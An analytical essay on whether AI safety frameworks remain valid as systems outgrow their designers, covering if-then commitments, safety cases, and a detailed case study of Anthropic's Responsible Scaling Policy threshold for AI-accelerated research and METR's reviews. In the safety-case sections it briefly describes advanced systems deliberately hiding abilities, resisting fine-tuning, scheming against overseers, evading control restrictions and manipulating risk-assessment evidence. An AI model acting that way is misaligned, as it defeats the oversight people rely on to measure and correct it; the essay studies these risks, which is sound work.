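# Whether AI safety frameworks can remain valid as systems grow more capable than their designers

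## What a safety framework assumes and why growing capability may undo it

An AI safety framework is a set of written rules that specify which abilities of AI systems count as dangerous, how to measure them, what safeguards they require and who decides. Most frameworks are company policies, and a few now have the force of law. AI companies began publishing them in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. That count comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the nonprofit that first proposed such policies and also tests AI models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 call for similar documents from developers.

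A safety framework's rules fit the AI systems its designers knew when they wrote it. People disagree about whether such rules can keep risk low once systems become more capable than their makers. The pessimistic argument is easy to state but hard to assess, partly because it combines claims of very different strength.

### The parts of a framework

METR's comparison lists nine elements, but six parts are enough to follow the argument. A threat model describes a plausible path from an AI system to severe harm. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. The other parts are a measurement, a safeguard, a decision-maker and a revision rule, which specifies who can change the framework, when and how.

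Suppose a company sells a coding assistant and worries that criminals will use it to break into water utilities' computers. Its safety framework is one page long.

| Part | The company's rule | What the rule takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A criminal asks the assistant for help with an intrusion | Harm begins with a person's request |
| Capability threshold | The assistant can break into a practice network without human help | Below this level, the assistant adds little to what criminals can already do |
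| Measurement | Forty practice intrusions before each release; twenty successes mean the threshold is reached | The assistant performs at its best in the tests and gains no ability after release |
| Safeguard | A smaller model screens every answer and blocks attack code | The smaller model can recognise attack code |
| Decision-maker | A committee of five reads the test report and approves the release | The five can follow the report and would spot a mistake in it |
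| Revision rule | The committee reviews the framework once a year | A year is short compared with the time in which capability changes |

All six assumptions hold for an assistant that completes a programmer's half-written line of code. If the company then gives the same assistant a web browser and lets it work unattended for a week, the same framework protects less than it did, even though its text hasn't changed. The request in the first row may be innocent, with the intrusion as a by-product, and the smaller model may receive code unlike anything in its training.

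Real policies deal with such assumptions unevenly. All twelve in METR's comparison describe safeguards on the use of a model and provide for their own revision. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions for halting development. A test score means little unless testers try to draw out the model's full ability, but METR lists only seven policies that commit to doing so.

A framework is valid for a system if the risk is as low as stated in the framework whenever the developer meets its requirements. A developer can therefore comply with a framework that isn't valid. The water-utility company, for example, could run all forty tests honestly and on time under a framework that no longer protects anyone. Validity depends on the system as well as the framework, so a change to the system can make an unchanged framework invalid. A year without accidents doesn't establish validity,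 since the developer may just have been lucky.

A system can be more capable than its designers at one task or at nearly everything. A chess program that beats its programmers at chess doesn't undermine any safety rule, because they still know what the program connects to, what a bad result looks like and how to turn it off. The hard case is a system that outdoes them in nearly everything, including the skills they would use to check it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) grades safety arguments by how capable a system each could still cover. The middle grade is for systems that could automate at least half of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, in one or more of the ten largest economies. The top grade is for systems that are collectively superhuman and produce output that people cannot consistently and reliably evaluate, such as thousands of pages of specialised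 research a day.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the case against frameworks runs as follows.

1. The assurance that a framework gives depends on assumptions about what the system can do.
2. Designers choose assumptions that fit the systems they understand.
3. Growing capability makes some of those assumptions false.
4. The people who must notice this are the people whom the system is outgrowing.

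The conclusion is that a framework will eventually stop being valid, and the people who rely on it may not find out.

Premises 1 to 3 alone imply only that a framework needs upkeep, as fire regulations do. The alarming part of the conclusion depends on premise 4, which is much more plausible for a system that surpasses its designers in nearly everything than for one that surpasses them in a single skill. For example, committee members who could never find a software flaw themselves can still count how many practice networks the assistant broke into.

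Developers themselves supply good evidence for premise 2. In announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) recalled that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote the first version in September 2023. Models can now browse the web, run code, use computers and act over many steps without supervision, and each ability brought new risks. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), a preprint, describes the resulting mismatch in general terms. Only some of a system's abilities fall under a rule, and some rules cover abilities that the system lacks, which the preprint calls "governance theater". Its example of an uncovered ability is a browsing tool that can also send data out, with no rule about sending.

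Premise 3 is a bigger problem when the designers drew the rule narrowly. A filter for known attack code fails against a new kind of attack, but cutting the system off from the network stops many attacks that nobody has thought of. *The Two Boundaries* favours limits like the network cutoff, which cover an ability because of how the system is built.

An existing model can also become more capable without further training. The position paper *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) lists three ways this can happen: more computing at the time of use, better software around the model (often called scaffolding), and access to restricted assets. Each can come after the tests, so the assumption in the third row of the table can fail even if the company never trains another model.

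### If-then commitments

Most company frameworks tie the threshold to the safeguard with an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and if necessary the developer delays release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR in 2023, explained it at length in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed scientific review, describes these commitments as a key part of such frameworks.

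In his worked example, X is a "tripwire", the ability to advise an attacker so well that he has a substantial chance (say, above 10 percent) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The attacker is assumed to have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. Y is that the developer may release the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer who cannot meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. The commitment is attractive partly for political reasons, because people can sign it whether they expect a model to reach the tripwire next year or never.

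It is hard to find out whether X is true. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they succeeded in making the weapon. Karnofsky describes substitutes for it, ranging from harmless laboratory stand-ins and role-plays with human experts to the tests that evaluators mostly use, which are quick sets of questions made deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these easy tests is unlikely to manage the real task, but a model that does well may or may not manage it. A developer can leave a buffer by bringing in the safeguards when results suggest that the tripwire is near, which helps as long as the tests can still show how near it is.

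Anthropic has run into this limit in biology. Its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low", though the results are not strong evidence that risks are high either. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many then-current evaluations could look ill-conceived after another year or two, and that probably no one would ever be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely.

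The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky has since changed his mind about the larger strategy. Karnofsky now considers the reliance on specific commitments an error and prefers aspirational goals. This does not confirm the argument from capability, because only one of Anthropic's three reasons for restructuring its policy, the ambiguity of test results, is about measuring what models can do. The other two were an anti-regulatory political climate and safeguards that one company could hardly achieve alone.

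### Safety cases and the expiry of inability

A safety case reverses the burden of proof. Whereas an if-then commitment requires the developer to add protection when tests reveal a danger, a safety case requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. The method long predates the AI frameworks that borrowed it, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases are useful here partly because they put assumptions in writing as claims, which a critic can challenge one at a time.

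Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for an AI safety case into four kinds, and illustrate them with a robber and a diamond. An inability argument holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, just as an infant could not steal the diamond. A control argument holds that restrictions prevent the system from causing one, just as jail prevents a robber from stealing the diamond. A trustworthiness argument holds that the system could cause a catastrophe but will not, like someone who could steal the diamond but does not steal. A deference argument relies on a credible AI adviser vouching for the system, much as the diamond's owner might take the word of the head of a security firm.

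An inability argument starts with a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker and list the ways a system could cause a disaster. They then design safe "proxy tasks" that any system able to carry out those plans should be able to complete. The developer must show that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning (further training on examples of people doing them), that fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability exists, and that the system will not acquire the ability while in use. The argument also requires the red team to be roughly as inventive as the real attackers and the system itself.

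This kind of argument can stop being valid in two ways. The system may visibly pass the proxy tasks, in which case the developer needs a different argument. The argument may also fail without anyone noticing. Clymer and colleagues point out that an advanced system might deliberately hide its abilities, resist the fine-tuning meant to expose them, or devise strategies the red team never considered. Its scores would then stay low but no longer show that it lacks dangerous abilities. They rate tests of dangerous capability "strong" for practicality and for the confidence they can give, but "weak" for scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, such as copying itself across the internet at a profit.

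The open kind of expiry came quickly. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written around the start of 2025, described how developers had relied on low test scores to justify releases. One biology test, LAB-Bench, was released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 percent on the test's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 percent for human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in the article that inability arguments would fail over the next year, and he was close to right, at least about some dangers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced during 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a threshold had been crossed. This did not prove that the models were dangerous, but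 it left developers without the proof of safety that an inability argument needs.

Control arguments are the natural next step after inability arguments, but they share part of the problem. Their central claim is that users and systems cannot evade the restrictions, and developers support it with the same steps as before: a red team, a list of strategies and a demonstration that the strategies fail. Control is thus an inability argument about a harder task, and it also stops holding once systems become capable enough, though later. Trustworthiness arguments do not assume a limit on ability, but the developer must show that good behaviour in tests will continue in untested situations and that the system is not waiting for a good chance to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expect this to require fundamental research advances. Deference arguments rely on the adviser, whose honesty and judgement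 somebody then has to establish. These arguments therefore need stronger assumptions about what people know as they stop assuming that the system is weak.

Some of the fragility may come from misuse of the method. Feakins and colleagues object that most safety cases for AI are made only at release and rest on the developer's failure to find a problem. They note that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that passing its test flights is one piece of evidence among many. Safety engineers keep a safety case up to date until the system is retired. Clymer and colleagues limit their safety cases to a stated deployment window, and they want auditors to revoke approval if new evidence undermines the case. They also propose that outside experts write an opposing "risk case", but Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the British Ministry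 of Defence examined risk cases and rejected them.

An up-to-date document is still worth little if nobody understands it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) identify haste and AI-written text as two pressures that weaken understanding of safety cases, since such text can read coherently even when no person understands the system. They accept that every safety argument contains simplifications and ask whether each is "true enough" for the decision at hand. They tried this approach on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. One component of the example was Google DeepMind's published safety case about scheming, which is when a system covertly works against its overseers. One challenge they recorded was growth in capability during the period a safety claim covers, which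 could make a simplification that was true enough at first become false before the claim expires. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them out, so nobody knows whether the tests would identify a committee that lacks the understanding it needs.

### The questions that narrow systems forced

The problems discussed so far arise when systems become too strong. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that the frameworks fail earlier, when systems become general. They study British policing, which for years used narrow tools, such as a program that compares two faces or one that estimates the chance that a person will reoffend. To build such a tool, developers had to define the task, collect labelled examples and measure error, because training consists of reducing a measured error. They could then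 split the error rates by age or ethnicity to look for bias. A bounded output, such as a risk score, also made it fairly clear where the machine's contribution ended and an officer's responsibility began. Developers therefore had to address safety questions even if they didn't think of them as safety questions. The work was also slow and expensive, which kept the number of systems low enough for auditors to follow.

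A general-purpose model lets its users skip all this. A police force that wants summaries of witness statements can write a prompt without defining a correct summary. It would struggle to define one, since two different summaries can both be right and a summary made entirely of true sentences can mislead. Safety work becomes an optional addition to a tool that is already running.

Relins and Birks are just as sceptical of the usual remedy, which is to have a human review the output. They argue that an officer can find an error in a summary only by knowing what it should say or working that out from the statements, and then the tool has saved no work. If they are right, premise 4 requires only an ordinary system and a busy reader, not a superhuman system. But their argument is open to challenge, because it assumes that checking a summary takes about as much work as writing one.

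Their preprint has not yet passed peer review, and it presents an argument without new measurements. They concede that narrow tools had a poor record in criminal justice, so building them raised the right questions but did not guarantee good answers. The claim also fits a police force that buys a model better than the laboratory that trained it, since laboratories do test for dangerous abilities. The laboratories' frameworks can be read as an attempt to require the questions that building a narrow tool once made unavoidable, for a product whose uses nobody can list in advance.

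### Three forms of the argument

People who say that capability makes frameworks obsolete may mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

The first form of the argument is that a framework's assumptions go out of date but people can repair them. Revisions in which a developer names an assumption that failed, such as Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, are evidence for it. A framework that stayed valid through a large gain in capability without being revised would be evidence against it. Few developers would dispute this form, since all twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. The dispute is about how much a revision may change. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post defending Anthropic's rewrite, one commenter objected that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. The reply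 was that a completely new kind of risk management should be expected to change dramatically. Both can be true, because a framework needs revision to stay current, but outsiders can't rely on it much if its developer can revise it at will.

In the second form, developing a working replacement for a failed assumption takes longer than the time between significant gains in capability, so repairs cannot keep up with the growth that makes them necessary. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to resolve its uncertainty about biological risk, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This evidence comes from one company and one slow kind of experiment, and tests that run entirely on computers may keep pace better. Replacements that were ready before anyone needed them would count against this form, as would a marked slowdown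 in capability growth.

According to the third form, the designers cannot tell that an assumption has failed. This is the most serious version and the hardest to test, because everything would look fine whether or not the assumption had failed. Useful evidence has to come from situations in which somebody else knows the truth. For example, researchers can plant a flaw in a stronger system's work and see whether a weaker overseer finds it. The third form gains support if overseers miss more such flaws as the gap in ability widens, and loses some if they keep catching them at a steady rate. An accident traced to an assumption that had failed long before, while the tests still looked reassuring, would be strong evidence for it. Formal proofs about the limits of predicting a more capable system are also relevant, provided that real systems meet their conditions. Showing that designers don't understand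 a system is not enough to support the third form, because they may know that they don't understand it. Barrett and colleagues remark that an inability to understand a highly advanced system may itself be a useful thing to understand, and a committee that knows it cannot follow a safety case can refuse to approve the release.

Defenders of frameworks have three main replies. One is that authors can revise a framework as systems change, so each version only has to stay valid until the next. Another is that checking work is often easier than producing it, which would allow people to judge results they could never have reached themselves. The third is that institutions such as bank supervisors already oversee parties who know more than they do.

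## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its threshold for AI research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The policy covers several dangers, including biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems. One of its thresholds, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research, bears directly on whether any safety framework can last.

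A model that speeds up AI research brings every other threshold closer and leaves the designers less time to fix their rules. Anthropic says in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that acceleration in AI research alone could make all the other threats develop very quickly. A model that helps people make weapons, by contrast, creates one danger, and a developer can prepare safeguards against it.

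The table follows the threshold through the versions that changed it.

| Version | Threshold for AI research | What Anthropic would do on reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | An early guess: a model that would greatly help a malicious AI developer who obtained it | Not settled; a sketch of security strong enough to stop states |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI does all the work of an entry-level researcher, or one year brings two years' worth of 2018–2024 growth | Protect the model from theft by non-state groups at least, and make a strong case about misaligned goals |
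| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds | Apply more detailed safeguards for each |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Carry out company plans for security, monitoring and testing, and publish a report with outside review |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI could replace the whole research staff, or progress is twice what it would be without AI | The same plans |
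| 3.4, July 2026 | As in April, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen without AI | The same plans |

### From a guess about theft to a number

In the first version, Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level paired a range of abilities with the protections required for models with those abilities. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2. Anthropic described level 3 and promised to define level 4 before it trained a level-3 model. It did not try to define every level at once, because such a list "would almost certainly not stand the test of time".

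Anthropic mentioned AI research only in its guesses about level 4. It worried that someone could steal a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, "would be a massive boost to a malicious AI development program". It did not yet treat the speed of its own research as a danger.

Anthropic also promised in the document to pause scaling up its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the level they had reached. It added in a footnote that a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too.

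Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) introduced a measurable threshold for AI research. AI would cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher or by causing "dramatic acceleration", which meant that effective compute had grown, or was projected to grow, roughly 1,000-fold in one year. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 it grew about 35-fold a year, the product of a 4.2-fold increase in the computing power used to train leading models, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms, and a 3-fold gain from improvements made after training. At that rate, 1,000-fold growth would take about two years.

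Anthropic called the factor of 3 an informal estimate, and squaring the annual growth to get the threshold magnifies any error in that estimate. If the true factor were 2, annual growth would be about 24-fold and the threshold would be about 550.

Anthropic did not need to estimate this growth for every model. It considered a model safely below the threshold as long as the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This was an inability argument. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.

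In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level-3 protections as a precaution, after evaluators found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had released a level-3 model without first defining level 4 in the detail it had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". The company had dropped the promise in March, arguing that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in separate levels.

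The level-3 protections relied on classifiers, programs that block requests for help with such weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, and Anthropic took eleven months to notice. The lapse doesn't support the argument from capability, because it came from a failure to comply with the framework rather than from a clever model. But it shows that a false assumption about a safeguard can persist for months, even in a company that is looking for dangers.

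### The dropped promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans regardless of what its rivals do, but wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

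Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem, in which no party can achieve the result alone. If a careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development. The careful developer would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced systems. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

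In a footnote to the 2024 version, Anthropic said that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. This reversed the 2023 footnote. The 2026 rewrite structured the policy around this exception.

In the July 2026 text, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both of which depend on the threshold for AI research. In the first, Anthropic has crossed the threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor at or near the threshold can make such an argument, and Anthropic must match their protections. In other situations, Anthropic says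 it would "strongly consider" pausing but doesn't promise to.

Suppose that three developers adopt identical clauses and approach the threshold together, all with weak protections. None has to delay because of a clear lead, since none has one, and the other clause doesn't apply because none has competitors with strong safety measures. All three can continue while complying with their policies. This part of Anthropic's policy therefore works badly when every developer adopts it, although Anthropic has long hoped that other companies would copy the policy.

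Critics objected to the loss of the promise more than to the reasoning behind it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the pause as the only commitment in the 2023 policy that bound the company. That slightly overstates the case, since the policy also required tests at fixed intervals, but only the pause would have been expensive. Anthropic replied that a promise might make the world more dangerous if it hands the lead to less careful companies, and this argument has some merit. Either way, the change is weak evidence about the effects of growing capability, because a developer facing the same rivals could have made it even if its models had stopped improving.

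Anthropic replaced the promise with duties to disclose. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining danger. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and publicly grades itself against them. It found that listing the exact protections future models will need was too rigid, so it now describes the argument that a developer should be able to make.

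### Three definitions in five months

The February version, which lasted 37 days, kept the idea of two years of progress in one year but called its wording a "working operationalization", meaning a provisional way to make the idea measurable.

On 2 April Anthropic replaced its earlier threshold for AI research with one that its models could reach in two ways. First, they might become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as no more than five times what those people cost. Second, AI progress might run at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI. In the second case, Anthropic would also have to find it plausible that automation accounted for a substantial part of the doubling, and that progress could accelerate even more if the trend continued.

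Anthropic points out that doubling progress is a stronger condition than doubling researchers' output. A team that writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for the chips to run its experiments. In the company's example, effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, so doubled progress means 81-fold growth in a year.

The April wording required a comparison with how the company's research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. In July, Anthropic added a second comparison, with the fastest progress it had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly. Continuing the trend must now also seem "likely" to bring further acceleration, whereas previously the policy required only that it "could".

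Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some index. The easy discoveries then run out, so people working alone would manage only 5 points a year, but help from AI brings the total back to 10. The rate has doubled under the April wording, which compares it with what people would manage alone. The July wording compares it with the earlier rate of 10, so models would have to gain 20 points a year for the rate to count as doubled.

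Anthropic defends the change by saying that the threshold should capture the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster pace. If AI only offsets a slowdown, progress may continue without accelerating. This is reasonable, but the laboratory in the example would still depend on AI for half of its progress, and its managers might already find it hard to follow how their newest models were developed. The July wording leaves that danger to other parts of the policy.

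The change took effect on 8 July, one week before the cut-off date for the next Risk Report. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a laboratory crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way, he would expect it to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. The timing fits his suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Anthropic published its reason for the change and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic also said in the August report that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. If that was correct, Anthropic had not met the April condition either.

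### Tests, surveys and an index

The software tasks of two to eight hours could support an inability argument only while models failed them. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on three research tasks, each needing more than 40 hours of work, and that the model completed two. By August, scores on the best task tests were too high to distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low" but with noticeably less conviction.

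Writing harder tests is slow, because a 40-hour task takes far longer to design and check than a two-hour one, and METR's time-horizon tests have also run short of hard tasks. Anthropic therefore asked its own staff how much AI sped up their work. *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, discusses a Claude system card, the document that accompanies a new model, in which heavy users estimated their own speed-up at a median of two times and a mean of more than three. wunan did not believe the figures, because METR had earlier found that people tend to overestimate this effect.

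Measuring output avoids relying on people's impressions, but it requires other assumptions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, analyzed this figure using several standard economic models, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Under every model, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. Even if he is right, the threshold is not defined by output per researcher.

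The remaining measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale so that researchers can compare models that have no tests in common. A steeper rise in scores over time means faster progress. The index can remain useful after any one test saturates, as long as the company keeps adding harder ones. Its weakness is delay, because a change in slope becomes visible only after several models have appeared, and the research that produced them happened months earlier.

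### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

In May 2026, METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

The evidence relied heavily on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing of the questions could influence the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research long before it could automate all of it.

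METR agreed with the conclusion only because of its own evaluations since the release of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a major field. Based on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had reached a correct conclusion that it could not yet justify, and part of the missing support came from observing what happened after release. Waiting for that evidence would have been dangerous if the model could automate research.

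The second Risk Report appeared on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. Zinner (2026) recounts its argument in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Leading indicators, which move early, pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up of 2025, though it believed AI had become a key reason the faster trend continued. It concluded that it had not met the threshold.

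METR also reviewed this section, with access to the unredacted text, and published its findings on 5 November. It thought the public version understated the acceleration, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Researchers could disagree about the same figures, apparently without having been deceived by a model, because the figures fell almost exactly on the threshold and the definition required judgements about causes.

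### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published a second, broader study on the same day to find out whether progress at Anthropic had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the analysis drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data, from mid-August to late October. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

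Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings. The researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and internal analyses, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. They compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on the company's index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

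Anthropic estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 in a recent system card, and newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. Outsiders who rely on public releases will therefore tend to notice an acceleration later than the company does.

The slope of an index doesn't show what caused it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and judged that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, though other causes had likely played a large part in late 2025. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it held this view tentatively because its understanding of the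 bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

The central estimate is close to the threshold of 2, but the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the study cannot settle whether Anthropic had crossed it. The answer also depends on the baseline, which the July wording defines as the fastest sustained progress the company achieved without much help from AI. If the 2025 speed-up had causes other than AI, as Anthropic believes, then part of that faster period belongs in the baseline, and the ratio falls. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless concluded from the study and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

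There are other reasons to be cautious about the reported acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's warning that it might be confined to "well-specified tasks", which a computer or another model can grade automatically. Much research is less clearly defined and harder to grade. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rate look larger than it was.

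The public can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was describing. His argument is hard to dismiss, because the best evidence that a company has crossed this threshold also shows others how to cross it. Access has narrowed inside the company too. Anthropic previously had to share the full Risk Report with everyone who held regular clearance, but since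 July it has had to share it with a minimum of 200 employees.

### The prospectus and the system card

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which required it to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, it said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

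Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, is dated 9 November. Anthropic says in the card that it does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The two statements are compatible. The card assesses one model, Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic judged was not close to replacing its research staff, whereas the statement in the prospectus concerns the pace of progress across a series of models, including some that do not exist yet. The policy's threshold requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling, so Anthropic can meet it before any released model shows the full effect. The 2024 version already covered both projected and observed growth.

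Acting on expectations makes sense because much of the evidence, as Anthropic acknowledged, "is derived from lagging indicators". A company that waited for the index to confirm a doubling would make its safety decision after the research that decision was supposed to govern. But forecasts are harder to check than scores, and Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR said the redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

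### A late warning with few consequences

The case clearly supports the modest claim that frameworks go out of date and people can repair them. Anthropic revised this threshold repeatedly and usually explained what had been wrong with the old wording. The largest revision does not count as evidence, however, because competition drove it.

It also considerably supports the stronger claim that repair is slower than capability growth. The task tests saturated before Anthropic had an equally concrete replacement. In 2026 the company went through three definitions of the event it was watching for, and four months after the last one it declared that the event had happened. Security is the clearest example. In 2023 Anthropic predicted that models at this level would probably require new security techniques and several years of advance planning. In July 2026 its plan for the same threshold still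 included "moonshot" projects to explore how such security might be possible.

The most serious claim is that designers cannot tell when an assumption has failed. Anthropic's admission that it noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards gives this claim some support, but both the company and an outside reviewer did notice it. Slow indicators and a comparison that could not be observed caused the delay, and both would be a problem even if the models were no cleverer than the people using them.

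The difficulty could become more serious at this threshold, where Anthropic warns that AI systems may do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic plans to record all critical development work, which it calls "eyes on everything", and to use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. The plan depends on the AI doing the searching being trustworthy, or at least on somebody noticing if it is not.

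Defenders of the framework can reply that it worked. It produced a warning before any model could replace the research staff. It also gave METR, an outside organisation, enough access to challenge Anthropic's account, and METR said publicly that the company had understated the acceleration. Anthropic then declared the threshold met in the month it planned to go public, which was an inconvenient time to admit it.

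Anthropic declared the threshold met under the stricter July wording, so the change in wording delayed the declaration by at most four months. This weakens the objection that the company moved the threshold. The lag in the evidence is a more serious problem. If METR's plausible reading is right, Anthropic crossed the threshold by mid-July, reported in August that it had not, and corrected itself in November.

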